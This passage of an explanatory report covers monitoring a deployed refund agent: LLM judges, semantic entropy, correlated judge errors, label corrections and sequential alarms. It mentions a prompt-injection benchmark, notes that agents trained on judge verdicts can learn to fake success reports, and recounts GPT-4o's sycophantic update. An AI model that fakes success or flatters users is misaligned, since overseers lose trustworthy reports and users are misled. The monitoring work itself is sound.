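| Madvil and colleagues | GPT-5.4, call by call | 62% | 64% |
| Sanayei and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, whole trace | 22% | 4% |
| Sanayei and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron | 44% | 10% |

The percentages are comparable only within each 2026 paper. Madvil and colleagues count the share of the judge's reported errors that match a human annotation, while Sanayei and colleagues count the share of human annotations that the judge finds. If a trace contains ten errors and a judge correctly reports one and nothing else, the judge scores 100% on the first measure and 10% on the second. Both papers nevertheless found that the same model did much better when it examined the trace in parts.

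The human labels in TRAIL also have flaws. Madvil and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly called a tool with invalid arguments. The annotators blamed the tool in two steps and the model in the next two, although the cause was the same each time. A judge that consistently blamed the model would have lost points on the first two.

Other tests show that judges have trouble locating errors. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.4 found the first error in 14.9% of traces, or 17.5% with the help of Claude Code. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), seven recent models averaged 40% to 44% at finding the step that caused a failure, counting answers up to three steps early as correct. On tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the range was 51% to 66%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older model, never identified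 the exact step in TRAIL's traces, while always guessing the middle step was right 10% of the time on research traces and 3% on coding traces.

The refund team needs to know which step went wrong to fix the agent, but not to estimate how many runs fail. A judge that is good at estimating the failure rate may be poor at identifying the faulty step. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught 257 of 300 faulty runs but misclassified the error in 74 of them, so a chart of error types based on its verdicts would have been misleading.

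These results leave some doubt about how well judges work in ordinary use. Naveed and colleagues found that most evidence on monitoring generative AI comes from non-academic sources and vendors' claims. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks and, like the Scale AI researchers, tested their own system.

### Suspicious but harmless runs

A judge can also react to how a run looks instead of what happened in it. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) generated 12,536 artificial traces to study prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Their benchmark, *AgentDrift*, which is unrelated to Rath's index, includes 1,500 "hard negatives", harmless runs that look suspicious. In one, an email asks the user to forward a document to the company's own audit address.

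The researchers had a language model check every trace and its labels against a list of requirements. The model rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, often because it judged their content suspicious enough to be labeled malicious. When the researchers read a sample of 1,200 traces themselves, including 200 hard negatives, they found 99.6% of the labels correct. The model also reported that labels were in the wrong order, but a program checked every trace and found the order correct.

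The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model that had also generated the traces, so a current model might do much better. Still, the test shows why a team should include harmless runs that look bad. For example, a customer might ask for a refund by gift card because the bank has closed the original card. If the shop's policy allows this, a judge that flags every mention of a changed payment method would raise many false alarms.

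### Biases and updates

Mohammadi lists several biases that earlier researchers found in LLM judges. Position bias is when the order of the answers affects which one the judge prefers. Verbosity bias favours long answers, and self-preference favours text from the judge's own model. Judges can also be too lenient.

Position bias is fairly easy to control in pairwise comparisons. Suppose two versions of the refund agent are equally good, but the judge picks whichever run comes first 60% of the time. If the old version always comes first, it will appear to win 60 to 40. Showing each pair in both orders removes this advantage. Verbosity bias is more of a problem for monitoring over time. If a model upgrade made the agent's messages longer, the judge's scores could rise even if its refund decisions were no better.

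A change in the judge can also look like a change in the agent. Mohammadi repeated the support-desk test two months later with the same judge model but a newer version of the software that ran it. The reply-only judge gave the same verdict on only 289 of the 400 runs, and the number of correct runs it flagged fell from 33 to 23. A team tracking this judge would have seen an apparent improvement even though the agent's runs were identical. The step-checking judge was much more stable, giving the same verdict on 392 runs.

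A provider's update to the judge's model could have a similar effect or a larger one. The team should therefore fix the judge's version where it can and keep a set of old traces to grade again after each update. If the judge now flags 23% of traces that it used to flag 33% of the time, the team knows that it can't compare this month's score with last month's. (With some human labels, it can also correct for the judge's error rate.)

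The team should be careful about using the judge's verdicts to train the agent. Sanayei and colleagues warn that a model trained this way can learn to write convincing reports of success instead of doing the work. The agent's score from the judge would then rise as the judge became less useful.

### Repeating the run

An agent that is guessing will probably give a different answer the next time. Self-consistency, a method that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses this by sampling several answers to the same question and choosing the most common. For monitoring, the level of agreement among the answers can be used to measure uncertainty.

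This needs some way to decide whether two answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The method samples several answers to the same question and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model decides. "We've issued your refund" and "your refund has gone through" would probably share a group. The method then calculates

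semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) × ln p(C)

where the sum runs over the groups C. The probability p(C) is the total probability of the answers in a group, or simply the group's share of the samples if the API doesn't return probabilities. The entropy is zero if all answers mean the same thing, and rises as the answers spread more evenly over more meanings.

Suppose the team replays the kettle request ten times. The agent pays six times, escalates three times and refuses once, so the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. If it pays all ten times but words each message differently, the semantic entropy is zero. Entropy computed on the exact texts would be ln 10, or 2.30, and would wrongly make the agent look very unsure.

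Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on question answering with several models. Its average AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy. They designed it for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily with details such as the random seed, and don't claim it detects errors a model makes consistently.

That limitation matters a great deal for the refund agent.

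| Ten replays of one request | Semantic entropy | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten refunds under the current policy | 0 | All right |
| Ten refunds under last year's policy | 0 | All wrong |
| Five refunds and five escalations over a blurred photograph | 0.69 | All acceptable |
| Six refunds, three escalations and one refusal of a clear claim | 0.90 | Six right |

If an agent applies last year's policy in every run, its runs will agree perfectly even though the rule is wrong, and more replays won't reveal the error. The blurred photograph is the opposite case, with high entropy although nobody made a mistake. High entropy can still be a good reason to send a case to a reviewer, but low entropy doesn't prove that the decision was right.

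With an agent, the team also has to decide where to start the replay. Suppose the agent classifies an ambiguous request as "damaged" half the time and "unwanted" the other half, then always pays for damaged goods and refuses unwanted ones. The entropy is 0.69 if the team replays the whole run, but zero if it replays only the last step, because the earlier steps have already fixed the category.

*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by separating the uncertainty of the current decision from the uncertainty it inherits from earlier ones. In the example, all of the uncertainty is inherited. *SAUP* (2025) also carries uncertainty forward through the run, but weights each step according to the agent's situation. An unsure choice of greeting should count less than an unsure choice of order number. Yagubyan found that repeated runs mostly diverge within the first two steps,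 which is another reason to replay from the beginning.

Replays need the same frozen tools as probes, or the shop might refund the same kettle ten times. Replaying all 1,000 daily runs ten times would also add the cost of 10,000 runs a day, so the team would probably replay only a sample.

### Asking several judges

A majority vote among three judges that are each right 80% of the time might do better than one judge alone. If their errors are independent, all three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the extra judges add cost without improving accuracy.

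Under independence, the judges' agreement also reveals their accuracy without any labels. Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracies of two judges who each label a run good or bad. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

g₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

which can be rearranged to

(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1) = 2g₁₂ − 1

Three judges give three such equations with three unknowns. If the first two agree on 74% of runs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, the right-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the first judge is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for the second judge and 70% for the third. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit equally well, so the team also has to assume that the judges are better than chance.

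This simple version assumes that each judge is equally accurate on good and bad runs. Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979, using clinicians' assessments of patients as the example. It starts with rough labels, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate how often each assessor makes each kind of error. It then recalculates the probable labels, giving more weight to the more reliable assessors, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The standard version still assumes that, among runs with the same true label, each assessor's errors are independent of the others'.

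Shared errors can make the estimate far too high, because the formula can't distinguish agreement on a wrong answer from agreement on a right one. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time, but 15% of runs contain a mistake that all three miss, and their remaining errors are independent. Each pair then agrees on about 91% of runs. From that, the formula estimates each judge's accuracy at 95% instead of 80%, and even the majority verdict is right only 84% of the time.

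Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of leaderboard questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their providers and architectures differed, so using judges from three companies doesn't guarantee independence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved, and that judges favour models similar to themselves. A judge may therefore be especially generous to an agent built on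 a related model.

Repeated samples from one judge are even less likely to be independent. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three samples from the step-checking judge, which roughly tripled the running time without measurably improving accuracy. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three samples had flagged the run. Flagging a run whenever any sample did would have caught 18 of the 50, but also flagged 2% of correct runs.

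Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses it to test whether a group of judges can be as accurate as the team requires. Suppose the team requires every judge to be right on at least 90% of runs, and two judges disagree on 30 out of 100. If each run is either right or wrong, one of the two judges made an error in every disagreement. At least one of them therefore made 15 or more errors and can't be more than 85% accurate. For more judges and other requirements, the method searches for combinations of error counts that fit the observed verdicts and raises an alarm if none meets the requirement.

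This alarm never goes off falsely, because it relies only on counting and doesn't assume that the judges' errors are independent. But it doesn't identify the bad judge, and its silence doesn't show that the judges are accurate. If all the judges have last year's refund policy in their prompts, they can agree on every run and still be wrong about every request that the new limit affects. If the team updates the policy for only one of two otherwise perfect judges, they will disagree on those requests, which are about one in ten. At least one judge must then be wrong on at least 5% of runs, so the alarm would go off if the shop required 96% accuracy.

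## How much do a few human labels and late outcomes add?

A judge's count of failures is usually wrong, but a shop can correct it by having people label some of the runs the judge has graded. At ten minutes per run, 300 labels take 50 hours, which the shop could perhaps manage every month.

### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose 5% of runs fail, and the judge flags 80% of failed runs and 10% of good ones. Out of 1,000 runs, it flags 40 of the 50 failures and 95 of the 950 good runs, so the measured failure rate is 13.5%. Most of the flags are false alarms because good runs are much more common than failures.

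Screening tests for diseases have the same problem. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and explained how to adjust it. Write F for the share of runs the judge flags, h for the share of failures it catches (its sensitivity) and e for the share of good runs it flags by mistake (one minus its specificity). If θ is the true failure rate, then

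F = θh + (1 − θ)e

and solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (F − e) / (h − e)

For the refund judge, this is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 5%. The shop estimates h and e from runs that both the judge and the reviewers have graded.

The correction is only as accurate as those two rates. If an update makes the judge clear 85% of good runs instead of 90%, it will flag 18.25% of runs. A team that doesn't notice will still subtract 10%. The formula will then give 0.0825 / 0.70, or about 12%, so the failure rate will appear to have more than doubled even though the agent hasn't changed.

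The denominator, h − e, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags good and bad runs equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies errors. The same error that adds about 7 percentage points to the corrected rate when J is 0.7 would add about 24 when J is 0.2.

Sometimes the corrected failure rate is impossible, which at least makes the problem visible. If the judge flagged only 8% of runs, for example, the corrected rate would be −2.9%. According to Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, a result below zero or above one is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. The team should then check the judge's false alarm rate before reporting a failure rate of zero.

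Correcting for the judge's errors matters most when failures are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a GPT-5.4 judge to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, and estimated the judge's sensitivity at 87.1% and its specificity at 96.8%. Where the judge found about 20% of pairs similar, the correction changed the figure by less than one point. If the judge had found 5% similar, the same error rates would give a corrected figure of 2.1%.

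### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose a correction that doesn't use h and e separately. It takes the judge's count for all runs and subtracts the amount by which the judge overcounted in the labelled sample:

estimate = flagged share of all runs − (flagged share of labelled runs − failed share of labelled runs)

Suppose the judge flags 13.5% of all runs and 15% of a random sample of 300, and reviewers find that 6% of the sample failed. The judge overcounted by 9 percentage points in the sample, so the estimated failure rate for all runs is 13.5% − 9%, or 4.5%. The method requires no assumptions about how the judge works, but its basic form requires the labelled runs to come from the same distribution as the others. A random sample of the current month's runs meets this condition.

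The method can still do worse than ignoring the judge. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = failed share of labelled runs + λ × (flagged share of all runs − flagged share of labelled runs)

A λ of 1 gives the plain method, and a λ of 0 uses only the labels. If the judge grades far more runs than the reviewers do, the best λ is the covariance between the verdict and the label, divided by the variance of the verdict. For the refund judge that is 0.28, so the tuned estimate in the example is 6% + 0.28 × (13.5% − 15%), or 5.6%. This is slightly lower than the reviewers' figure because their sample happened to contain more flagged runs than usual.

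The table shows each method's standard error in percentage points, assuming 300 random labels, a true failure rate of 5% and a very large number of judged runs. The second judge catches 97% of failures and flags 2% of good runs, as Sauron did in its test on planted faults. The figures follow from the variance formulas for judges with yes/no verdicts in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

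| Method | Judge that catches 80% and clears 90% | Judge that catches 97% and clears 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.52 | 0.86 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 1.81 | 0.82 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 1.13 | 0.71 |

The shop would do better to ignore the first judge's verdicts than to use either of the two untuned corrections. Only 5% of runs fail, but the judge is wrong about 10.5% of all runs, so its overcount of failures is harder to estimate than the failure rate itself.

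With the first judge, the tuned method helps only a little. It makes 300 labels as informative as about 375 labels alone, which saves about 12 hours of review. With the second judge, it makes them as informative as about 940. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the tuned method is the most precise way to combine a yes/no verdict with random labels unless the team makes further assumptions, so a better judge would help the shop more than a better formula. The tuned method's gain may be smaller in practice, because the team has to estimate λ from a sample with only about 15 failures.

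Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats labels alone. To meet their condition, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad runs must be about 85% accurate if half of all runs fail, and nearly 96% accurate if 5% fail. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

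### Reusing old labels

Lee and colleagues still recommend Rogan-Gladen because it can work with old labels. Unlike prediction-powered inference, it stays correct when the failure rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates on good runs and on bad runs stay the same. Here is what each method would report on average if the shop used February's labels to correct March's verdicts.

| What changed in March | True failure rate | Rogan-Gladen | Plain | Tuned |
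|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The agent fails twice as often | 10% | 10% | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| The judge clears 85% of good runs, not 90% | 5% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 6.4% |

The tuned method relies least on the judge, and its estimate barely changes when either the agent or the judge gets worse. The Rogan-Gladen estimate correctly shows the agent's decline, but when the judge gets worse, it wrongly shows another decline in the agent. With a new random sample in March, all three methods would be about right in every row.

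A new agent model can also make old labels useless, even if the judge stays the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan-Gladen, with one set of error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The tuned method used separate labels for each model and correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was much too large.

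The refund team has to make the same comparison when its provider upgrades the agent's model. It would need labels for the new model's runs to tell whether the failure rate had changed. Regrading old traces is a good test for changes in the judge, but it wouldn't reveal whether the judge has trouble with the new model's style.

Fiedler notes that evaluators commonly report raw verdicts without a correction or a confidence interval. Under his checklist, they should name the correction, explain where the labels came from, give an interval and state which sources of chance it covers, and report the judge's sensitivity and specificity. They should also make a weaker claim if the judge is weak. The refund team could write that its judge flagged 13.5% of 30,000 runs, that people labelled a random 300 of them, and that the tuned estimate of the failure rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from 2.8% to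 7.2%. It would also report the judge's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%.

### Random or targeted labels

The choice of runs to review affects both how many failures reviewers find and how well they can estimate the failure rate. Reviewers who want to find mistakes will start with the flagged runs. For the refund judge, about 30% of flagged runs are real failures, compared with 1.2% of unflagged runs.

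| How the shop spends 300 labels | Failures found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs, tuned method | 15 | 1.13 |
| 150 flagged runs and 150 others, weighted | 46 | 0.91 |
| 300 flagged runs | 89 | No estimate |

Labelling only flagged runs is the best way to collect mistakes to fix, but the 30% failure rate among them is a poor guide to the rate across all runs. The split sample can be used to estimate that overall rate if the team picks runs at random within each group. The team multiplies the failure rate among flagged runs by their share of traffic (13.5%), does the same for the other runs (86.5%) and adds the two results.

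The split sample is more precise on average, but a few runs can change its estimate substantially. Each failure among the 150 unflagged runs adds 0.58 points to the estimate, while each failure among the flagged runs adds only 0.09. On average, the reviewers will find fewer than two failures among the unflagged runs, and in about one sample in six they will find none. They would then have no direct evidence about the failures the judge misses, so labelling more unflagged runs is worthwhile if the judge is likely to miss certain kinds of failure.

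Random samples often miss rare failures. If reviewers find no failures in 300 random runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, because at that rate 300 runs would contain no failures only about 5% of the time. An agent that does 1,000 runs a day could therefore still be failing ten times a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take reviewing about 3,000 runs without finding a failure, or 500 hours of work. For a rare but serious failure, such as paying without an identity check, a rule applied to every run is far more useful.

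### When the reviewers disagree

The formulas treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, saying that labellers either agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure. When failures are rare, even careful reviewers can make enough mistakes to distort the result.

Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of failures and wrongly fails 3% of good runs. If the true failure rate is 5%, reviewers will report an average of 7.35%, and more labels of the same quality won't bring that figure down. If their mistakes are independent, two reviewers will agree on about 94% of runs. Most of that agreement is on good runs, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.53.

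The team can have two people label some of the same runs independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, and have a third settle any disagreements. It may be better to separately report cases with more than one acceptable answer, such as the one with the blurred photograph. If 12 of the 300 runs are clear failures and reviewers can't agree on another 9, the team can say that between 4% and 7% of the sample failed, depending on how strictly one reads the policy.

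### Late outcomes and customers' reactions

Customers and staff also produce evidence about the agent's work with little extra effort. Each of these signals is like a judge with its own catch rate and false alarm rate, except that people decide which runs produce a signal.

| Signal | What it may reveal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Reopened ticket | The agent didn't solve the problem | Some customers give up, and others return with a new question |
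| Override by staff | The agent made the wrong decision | Staff see mostly escalated or disputed cases |
| Edit to a draft reply | The agent's message was wrong or unclear | Many edits concern tone, and busy staff may send a bad draft unchanged |
| Complaint | The agent refused a valid claim | Customers whom the agent overpaid don't complain |
| Abandoned session | The agent frustrated the customer | A satisfied customer may also leave without a word |

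A signal's catch rate can change without any change in the agent. If staff overrode 8% of the decisions they saw in February and 4% in March, the agent may have improved, or the staff may have come to trust it and stopped checking. The team could test the staff by adding 20 known errors to their queue, with payments disabled. If the staff caught eight, they would be missing 60% of errors. Assuming they never override a correct decision, a 4% override rate would then suggest about 10% of decisions were wrong.

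Complaints are harder to correct in this way because the catch rate varies between customers. Someone wrongly refused $300 is more likely to complain than someone wrongly refused $10. If the agent made more mistakes on cheap orders and fewer on expensive ones, complaints could fall while the error rate rose. The team could instead send a random sample of one in fifty refusals to staff, who would decide again without seeing the agent's decision. These labels would include customers who would never have complained.

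Abandoned sessions can make the other figures look better. In the earlier example with easy and hard requests, the agent's accuracy was 88%, and a fifth of the requests were hard. If half of the customers with hard requests gave up before a decision, accuracy on the remaining runs would rise to 91%, even though a tenth of all customers had left without a decision. The team should therefore count unfinished runs as a separate result.

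Some outcomes are reliable but arrive late, such as when the warehouse finds a brick in a returned parcel. Recent refunds look better than older ones because the warehouse has had less time to find problems, so the team should compare refunds at the same age. Suppose the warehouse found fraud in 0.4% of February's refunds within a week, and in 1% eventually. If it finds fraud in 0.6% of March's refunds within a week, the final figure will be about 1.5%, provided the warehouse works at the same speed. This method covers only refunds the agent issued, because a customer who is refused a refund may never return the parcel.

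Prediction-powered inference can use even a biased signal, and it is safer than treating that signal as a label. The prediction in the formula need not come from a language model. It could be whether the customer wrote again within a week, as long as the team has this information for every run and labels a random sample. If the signal turned out to be unrelated to failure, the tuned method would give it little weight.

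### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI had far more user feedback than any shop has when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

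The update had added a reward signal to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This and other changes had each looked beneficial by themselves, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. The company also tried the new model on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. The company went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

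OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, showed that something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The A/B test wasn't an independent check on the training. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and the update trained the model partly to earn them. If people tend to reward agreement, a more agreeable model will do well in both the training and the test. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

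The refund team would have a similar problem if it tuned its agent to please customers. An agent that paid every claim would get excellent ratings, even from customers who had broken their own kettles. The shop would need its random audits or warehouse records to see how much the invalid refunds cost.

OpenAI now says it will block a launch because of qualitative signals even when A/B results look good. The testers were right in this case, but one case doesn't show how often such doubts are false alarms. A team could find out by recording its reviewers' doubts before each release and checking later which ones were justified.

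## How are the signals turned into alarms, and what is known about how well they work?

Every signal varies by chance, so the refund team has to decide which changes to investigate. Suppose it tracks twelve independent metrics and tests each one at the 5% level every week. If nothing has changed, the chance that none of the twelve raises a false alarm is 0.95¹², or 54%. The team would therefore get at least one false alarm in 46% of weeks, or about 24 weeks a year. Even a single metric, tested weekly, would give at least one false alarm in 93% of years (1 − 0.95⁵²).

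People soon learn to ignore such alarms. If a real problem occurs in one week out of twenty and always sets off an alarm, only about 10% of the weeks with an alarm contain a real problem. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 sources report trouble with thresholds and alert quality, including engineers becoming desensitised to alerts.

### Correcting for many tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate equally among the tests. With twelve metrics, each is tested at the 0.42% level instead of 5%, and the chance of any false alarm in a given week is at most 5%, even if the metrics are related. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. A one-sided test detects a shift of three standard errors 91% of the time at the 5% level, but only 64% of the time at 0.42%.

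Repeated checks over time are harder to correct for because the team doesn't know how many there will be. It could divide a 5% chance of a false alarm among the weeks in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The total chance then stays below 5% however long monitoring continues, but by week 52 a result raises an alarm only if it would occur by chance no more than about once in 89,000 checks.

In simulations for *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) rechecked an ordinary confidence bound as data arrived, and its false alarm rate soon exceeded the intended 10%. A Bonferroni correction fixed this, but at every sample size they considered, its bounds were looser than those from a method designed for continuous checking.

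### Adding up small changes

A weekly test ignores all the earlier weeks, so it can miss a small, lasting change for months. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small departures instead. If the agent escalated 10% of requests in February, the team could calculate each day

S = max(0, yesterday's S + today's rate − 10 − 0.5)

with rates in percentage points, and raise an alarm when S reaches 5. The 0.5 is an allowance for harmless variation. Starting from zero, three days with rates of 11.4%, 9.8% and 12.0% would give sums of 0.9, 0.2 and 1.7.

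With 1,000 runs a day, this chart would raise a false alarm about once in four years and would detect a rise to 11% after about ten days. An alarm based on each day's rate alone would need a limit of about 13% to give equally few false alarms, and would take about two months to detect the same rise.

These figures assume that the days are independent and that 10% is the right baseline. If the normal rate were 10.5%, perhaps because February was a quiet month, the chart would raise an alarm about every six weeks. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends this kind of monitoring for deployed language models but doesn't test it. It also notes that successive interactions often depend on one another, and that the team may have to replace its calibration after an alarm.

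### Tests that allow constant checking

Newer sequential tests keep the chance of a false alarm within a set limit, however often the team checks the results. They are easiest to understand as a bet. The team starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the agent fails in at most 5% of runs. Each day, reviewers label ten random runs. Each failed run doubles the team's money (10% / 5%), and each good run multiplies it by 0.947 (90% / 95%). These multipliers compare a 10% failure rate, which the team wants to detect, with the 5% limit.

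If the true failure rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947, which is 1, so the bet is fair. Statisticians call the stake in a fair bet a test martingale and its value at any moment an e-value. A fair bet that starts at $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20 (Ville's inequality), so if the team raises an alarm at $20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the test. If the failure rate doubled to 10% at the start, the alarm would come after roughly 160 labels, or 16 days. With twelve such tests, the team could keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% by raising each alarm at $240.

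A long healthy period makes the test slow. After 300 labels at a failure rate of 5%, the stake would typically be below one cent, and winning that back would take about 240 extra labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any of them does. The guarantee then concerns the average time to a false alarm, which is at least 1/δ steps if each test has level δ. At 5% that is only 20 labels, so the team needs a much stricter level. To guarantee an average of at least a year between false alarms, each stake would have to reach $3,650, and the alarm for a doubled failure rate would take about 40 days. (For this particular bet, the highest of the restarted stakes follows a CUSUM chart on a logarithmic scale.)

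E-values also let reviewers decide what to check as they go. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents a framework in which the auditor doesn't have to choose the subgroups or the sampling plan in advance. If reviewers noticed several bad decisions about sofas, they could check more decisions about sofas without invalidating the test.

### Alarms for harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test checks whether the model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerance the team chooses. It computes an upper bound on the old error rate and a lower bound on the current one, and raises an alarm only if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. Suppose reviewers found 15 failures among 300 runs in February. The observed failure rate is 5%, but the upper bound is about 8.1%. With a tolerance of three points, the alarm goes off only when the lower bound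 on the current rate is above 11.1%. Labeling more runs in February would make the test more sensitive in March.

The test was tried on an image classifier that reads handwritten digits, with three kinds of distortion. Shifting the digits looks mildest to a person, but it was the only distortion that consistently triggered an alarm set for a ten-point rise in errors. A drift score might well have reacted to all three. The test needs true labels for some cases, though they can arrive late. Amoukou and colleagues built their label-free alarm on the same test.

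To detect gradual changes, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which can hide a late rise. If the refund agent failed in 5% of runs for 200 days and then in 15%, the average would take another 86 days to pass 8%. The team should therefore restart the test regularly.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines human labels with a model's verdicts, using the correction from prediction-powered inference. In one experiment, a small language model answered exam-style questions that became harder at step 200. Each step supplied one true label and 15 labels from another model. The average error passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, or about step 450 when GPT-4.1 was the labelling model, compared with 530 for the true labels alone. The gain is modest,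 and the delays are long for a test that allowed a false alarm rate of up to 25%.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method within a single run. A judge scores the run after every step, and the method calculates how much more probable the scores so far would be for a failed run than for a successful one. It stops the run when that ratio reaches 20, which should stop at most 5% of successful runs by mistake. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that this guarantee weakens in practice, when it depends on a calibration sample. For the refund agent, such a test could send a doubtful case to staff before the payment, but it wouldn't show whether March was worse than February.

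### A monitoring plan for the refund agent

Some signals don't need a statistical test. Even one payment made without an identity check is worth investigating, while a change in the mix of requests can wait for the weekly meeting.

| Signal | Change it can detect | Failure it misses | Labels needed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on every run | A forbidden payment or a false claim of payment | A wrong decision that breaks no rule | None | Block the call and read the trace |
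| Policy version in each trace | An agent working from an old policy | A misreading of the new policy | None | Refresh the agent's copy |
| PSI or percentages for requests, outcomes and cost | A new mix of requests or decisions | Errors that leave the shares unchanged | None | Compare segments at the weekly meeting |
| Daily probe set | A changed model, prompt or tool | New kinds of request | None to detect a change | Check recent releases and ask the provider |
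| LLM judge on a sample | More runs that look faulty | Mistakes the judge shares with the agent | Some, to correct its count | Send flagged runs to reviewers |
| Ten random human labels a day | A higher failure rate | Rare failures | 300 a month | Restore the last good version |
| Second decision on one in fifty refusals | More wrongful refusals | Invalid refunds | One staff decision per case | Pay the customer and look for a pattern |
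| Warehouse findings | More fraudulent returns | Wrongful refusals and very recent errors | Arrive weeks late | Tighten checks on similar orders |

When the shop changes its refund policy, someone has to update the rules, the expected probe results and the judge's prompt the same day.

### From an alarm to a cause

Suppose escalations rise from 10% to 15% of an agent's 1,000 daily runs, or from 100 to 150. The team first splits the runs by type of request. The agent escalated 80 of the 300 requests about damaged goods, while the rate for everything else was still 10%. The team then compares versions of the agent. A new version handled half of the damaged-goods requests but accounted for 65 of the 80 escalations. Finally, the team checks the steps in those 65 runs and finds that the tool that reads customers' photographs often returned nothing. The team can now restore the old photo tool and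 see whether escalations fall.

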